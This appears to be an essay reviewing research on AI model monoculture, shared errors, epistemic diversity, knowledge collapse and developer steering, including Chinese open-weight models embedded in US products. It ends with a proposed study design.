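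Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models often give similar answers to open-ended requests. They put 100 such requests to more than 70 models and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river, and many others compared it to a weaver. DeepSeek's V3 and GPT-4o wrote advertisements for phone cases that shared whole phrases.

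Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept that river metaphors are common. They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, and 80.5% used a river. But they object that Jiang's team compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer's team looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs passed the 0.8 similarity threshold that the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained. But neither study collected human answers for comparison, and many people asked for a metaphor about time would probably say "river" too.

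Schaeffer and colleagues also showed that different prompts could make the answers more varied. This suggests that the models still contain the less common ideas and that users can get them by asking. But users can't count on this if the developer has trained the model to avoid an idea regardless of the prompt.

Shared mistakes might harm people's knowledge of the world in a way that shared metaphors do not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for such mistakes on multiple-choice tests. On one public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared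 more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so competition may be providing less variety as models improve.

The random baseline makes these figures look somewhat worse than they are. A good test question has a tempting wrong answer, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia, and people who don't know the answer tend to choose it too. Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree more often than chance predicts, even if neither has influenced the other. Whether models agree too much therefore depends on how much agreement one expects from independent respondents.

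In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, to estimate the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. He concluded that the models behave like a single oracle with some noise.

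His measure probably exaggerates this. He calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 1 or 0, from the forecast. Two forecasters who answered about 50% to everything would then have an error correlation close to 1, because both would be about 0.5 too low whenever an event happened and about 0.5 too high whenever it didn't. That correlation would reflect shared ignorance more than any shared mistaken idea. But all three models did share a real bias, since they overestimated how often events would happen.

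Copies of one model are the extreme case. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies betting in a simulated market had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. The difference is within the margin of error, but the group showed no gain from its size.

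None of these studies involved steering a model, and the shared errors presumably come mostly from similar training text and methods. Steering could reduce the problem or make it worse. If developers steered their models away from different conclusions, a user could find what one model left out by asking another. That would not work if a government or a large customer had required all the developers to steer away from the same conclusion.

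### Missing answers and majority defaults

A model can narrow what people know without making any mistakes. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, define epistemic diversity as the range of valid answers, explanations and ways of reasoning that a model gives its users. In two tests, every answer was correct but the range was narrow. There are at least 200 known proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but when the researchers asked leading models ten times for one, they got Euclid's every time. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein.

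Coverage is the share of valid answers that a model gives. An auditor could use it to look for steering, because an answer the model was trained to omit would never appear, however many times one asked. But coverage counts every valid answer equally. A student will hardly notice if a model omits one of 200 proofs, whereas a model that omits one of five explanations for why fish are dying might have left out the only true one. Measuring coverage also requires someone to decide which answers are valid.

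Abiri and Towfigh (2026) argue in *Epistemic Subordination* that models trained on the internet adopt the majority's way of knowing as their default and treat every other as a deviation. Minority views are "not censored but absorbed" into a system that seldom gives them prominence. A religious school that uses an AI tutor, for example, may import secular assumptions along with the lessons. Because training produces this default, Abiri and Towfigh want the law to govern how companies choose data and train models, not just what the models output.

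Their account explains how a society could lose sight of an opinion that nobody chose to suppress, a case Mill's picture of a censor does not cover. But they also claim that training makes the default irreversible and that later adjustments change a model's output "without altering what it knows". If the minority view remains in the model, users and developers can recover at least some of it, as Kirsten and colleagues did with stronger prompts. Their legal remedy is also risky, because a government with power over training data could use it to remove a minority's ideas as well as to protect them, and filtering the data is the hardest kind of steering to undo.

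Fazelpour and Fleisher distinguish the problem of a company discarding disagreement while building one model from the problem of many models resembling one another. The first can occur without the second. For example, three companies could each ignore dissenters but draw their majorities from such different populations that their models had quite different blind spots. That wouldn't help someone who relied on only one model, but it might be enough for society, because users of different models could correct one another if they talked.

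### Knowledge collapse

Omissions could also build up as models train on text that earlier models wrote. Damian Hodel and Jevin West of the University of Washington study what might happen over many rounds of such training. They describe knowledge collapse as "a degradation toward a narrow and potentially inaccurate set of ideas". It is closely related to model collapse, in which a model gets worse because developers repeatedly train it on its own output.

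Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether having several different models helps. In one version of the experiment, they trained a single copy of a very small model on a fixed collection of Wikipedia text. In others, they divided the same text at random among 2, 4 or 16 copies. The models then wrote continuations of Wikipedia passages. The researchers mixed these together, divided them equally among the models, and trained the models again on them. They repeated this for ten rounds.

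After each round, the researchers measured perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts real text, using Wikipedia passages kept out of the training. The single model did best at first because it had seen the most text, but it then deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 began badly and improved. The group of four had the best average over all ten rounds, and the best group size increased with the number of rounds counted.

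The pattern held for two families of small models. With a larger model, the single copy collapsed faster, and the best number of models over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real Wikipedia text at each round slowed the collapse but barely changed the best number of models.

This is only indirect evidence that variety among models protects knowledge. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts words, and a model could predict an encyclopedia's wording well while getting facts wrong. The models differed because they were trained on different random pages, not because they represented different views. They were also thousands of times smaller than today's chatbots, and real developers can filter out poor machine-written text.

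A rough calculation shows how steering might help narrow what people collectively know. Suppose 10% of the articles on a subject mention a certain objection. In each new generation of articles, models write half and people write half, and people mention the objection as often as it appeared in the previous generation. If every model avoids the objection, the share of articles that mention it halves each generation and falls to about 0.3% after five. If one model in four is free to mention it as often as people do, the share after five generations is about 1%. The objection becomes rare in both cases, but in the second, readers could find it in about three times as many articles.

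The calculation assumes that people only repeat what they read, but they also make their own observations. They can still see fish dying in the river, whatever they have read about it. Mill thought this is why people tend to rediscover a suppressed truth. So steering is more likely to delay a correction than to prevent it forever. The delay would probably be longest on subjects such as history, where people depend on records and can't repeat the events.

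### Rivals, other sources and skeptical users

Some direct evidence on whether people have begun to share the models' errors is reassuring so far. Spiro examined 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but this was because both were closer to what eventually happened. After he allowed for that, he detected no influence from the models. However, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated.

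The human crowd on Metaculus was also considerably more accurate than any of the three models, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model. The crowd had the advantage of combining many forecasts and being able to follow the news, and newer models would surely do better. Still, the result shows that a group with its own sources of information can correct a model. But these were experienced forecasters who tracked their accuracy, and a person asking a chatbot about a rash may have neither their skill nor their feedback.

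Having many rival AI models is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model to rank applicants, about 20% received none. Some of them may have been poorly qualified, but for the rest, applying to 20 firms helped much less than they might have expected. Similarly, 20 chatbots could all reject an idea that is unpopular but true.

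But rival models can expose steering without being independent on everything. One widely used model that states the missing conclusion may be enough, if people compare answers and journalists report the difference. Outsiders can also audit the models, as they have done with Chinese ones. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, where an auditor can find it. An auditor can also find an omission there, but only if they know what to look for.

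Users can also notice a slant. In the eight-week experiment, people with the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it as more biased than the control group rated theirs, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The differences were small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, but a company would care about losing even a few percent of its customers.

Telling people that they are reading an AI's work does not seem to make them more skeptical. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that AI-written messages moved readers' views of policies by almost ten points on a 100-point scale. Among readers whose message was labeled as AI-written, nearly 95% believed the label, but it did not significantly change how far the message moved them. However, when DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces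 persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT try to talk people out of economic misconceptions, it was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. Telling readers that a developer has steered its model on a subject, and in which direction, would therefore probably do more good than a general warning about AI.

That experiment also shows a drawback of skepticism, because ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists. If a developer is caught steering its model on politics, users may stop believing the model about vaccines too. The steering would then leave people with false beliefs on subjects where the developer had not steered the model.

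AI can correct many false beliefs if people trust it. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than their own openly persuasive conversation had. So a society that uses somewhat steered models might well know more than one that uses no models. The loss from steering is the difference between what people learn from a steered model and what they would have learned from the same model unsteered.

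### Steered models inside other firms' products

People can compare models only if they know which ones they are using, and often they don't. In a report published on November 20, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies increasingly build on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They wrote that a company can rename such a model and put it in another product "without disclosing its origin", and that each copy carries the original's training and behavior.

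Some US companies use Chinese models at considerable scale. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses a customized version of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another version summarizes roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls each day. The food delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each, and estimated that replacing one model could take six months. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely the models are used.

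Whether a downloaded model keeps the steering depends on how the original developer did it. An American firm that downloads DeepSeek's weights avoids the filter on DeepSeek's own service but still gets any refusals trained into the weights, as CrowdStrike's test showed. Further training can remove some of this steering, but a company that adapts a model to answer questions about refunds has no particular reason to retrain it on Chinese history, so most of the steering probably remains.

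This hardly matters for an assistant that changes bookings, since guests seldom ask it about Tiananmen Square. It would matter more in a homework tutor, a news summarizer or a research tool, where a product with an American name could give a user an answer shaped by Beijing's rules. A second product built on the same model might then seem to confirm that answer. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. They also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

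In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports that the committee chairs' remedies include a standard for tracing where models come from and an "AI bill of materials". The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They are mainly concerned about security and economic dependence, but a list of a product's components would also help users and auditors discount its answers about China. A ban across the economy, which the chairs did not propose, would have a drawback on Mill's view because Chinese and American models probably avoid different conclusions. People can use each to find what the other leaves out, as long as they know which one they are asking.

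### What a decisive study would measure

The persuasion experiments measured individuals, and the similarity studies measured models. To learn whether steering makes a society worse at finding the truth, researchers would have to study groups of people who talk to one another and can change their minds.

Researchers could recruit a few hundred groups and have each investigate a series of invented but realistic cases over several months, such as a disease outbreak in a fictional city. The researchers would know the right answers and release evidence gradually. They would randomly assign each group to use no model, an unsteered model, a model steered away from the true conclusion, or several models steered away from different conclusions. Other groups would use the steered model with a notice describing the steering. Participants could argue, gather evidence and consult other sources within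 the fictional world. The researchers would also run cases in which steering kept the models from stating a false conclusion, because steering may prevent errors as well as cause them.

To test whether steered answers narrow what people collectively know, researchers would record how many individuals were right, how often members of a group made the same mistake, and how often the majority was right. They would also record whether anyone raised the conclusion that the model avoided, and whether members could explain their answers.

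The most important measurement would be how long each group took to correct a mistake after evidence against it became available. If groups with the steered model took much longer than groups with the unsteered one, Mill's argument would apply almost fully to chatbots. If they caught up within days because one member had consulted another source, steering would be much less dangerous than critics and defenders of the federal order think. If groups with several differently steered models corrected mistakes as quickly as those with an unsteered one, governments would have more reason to protect competition among models than to require each model to be neutral.
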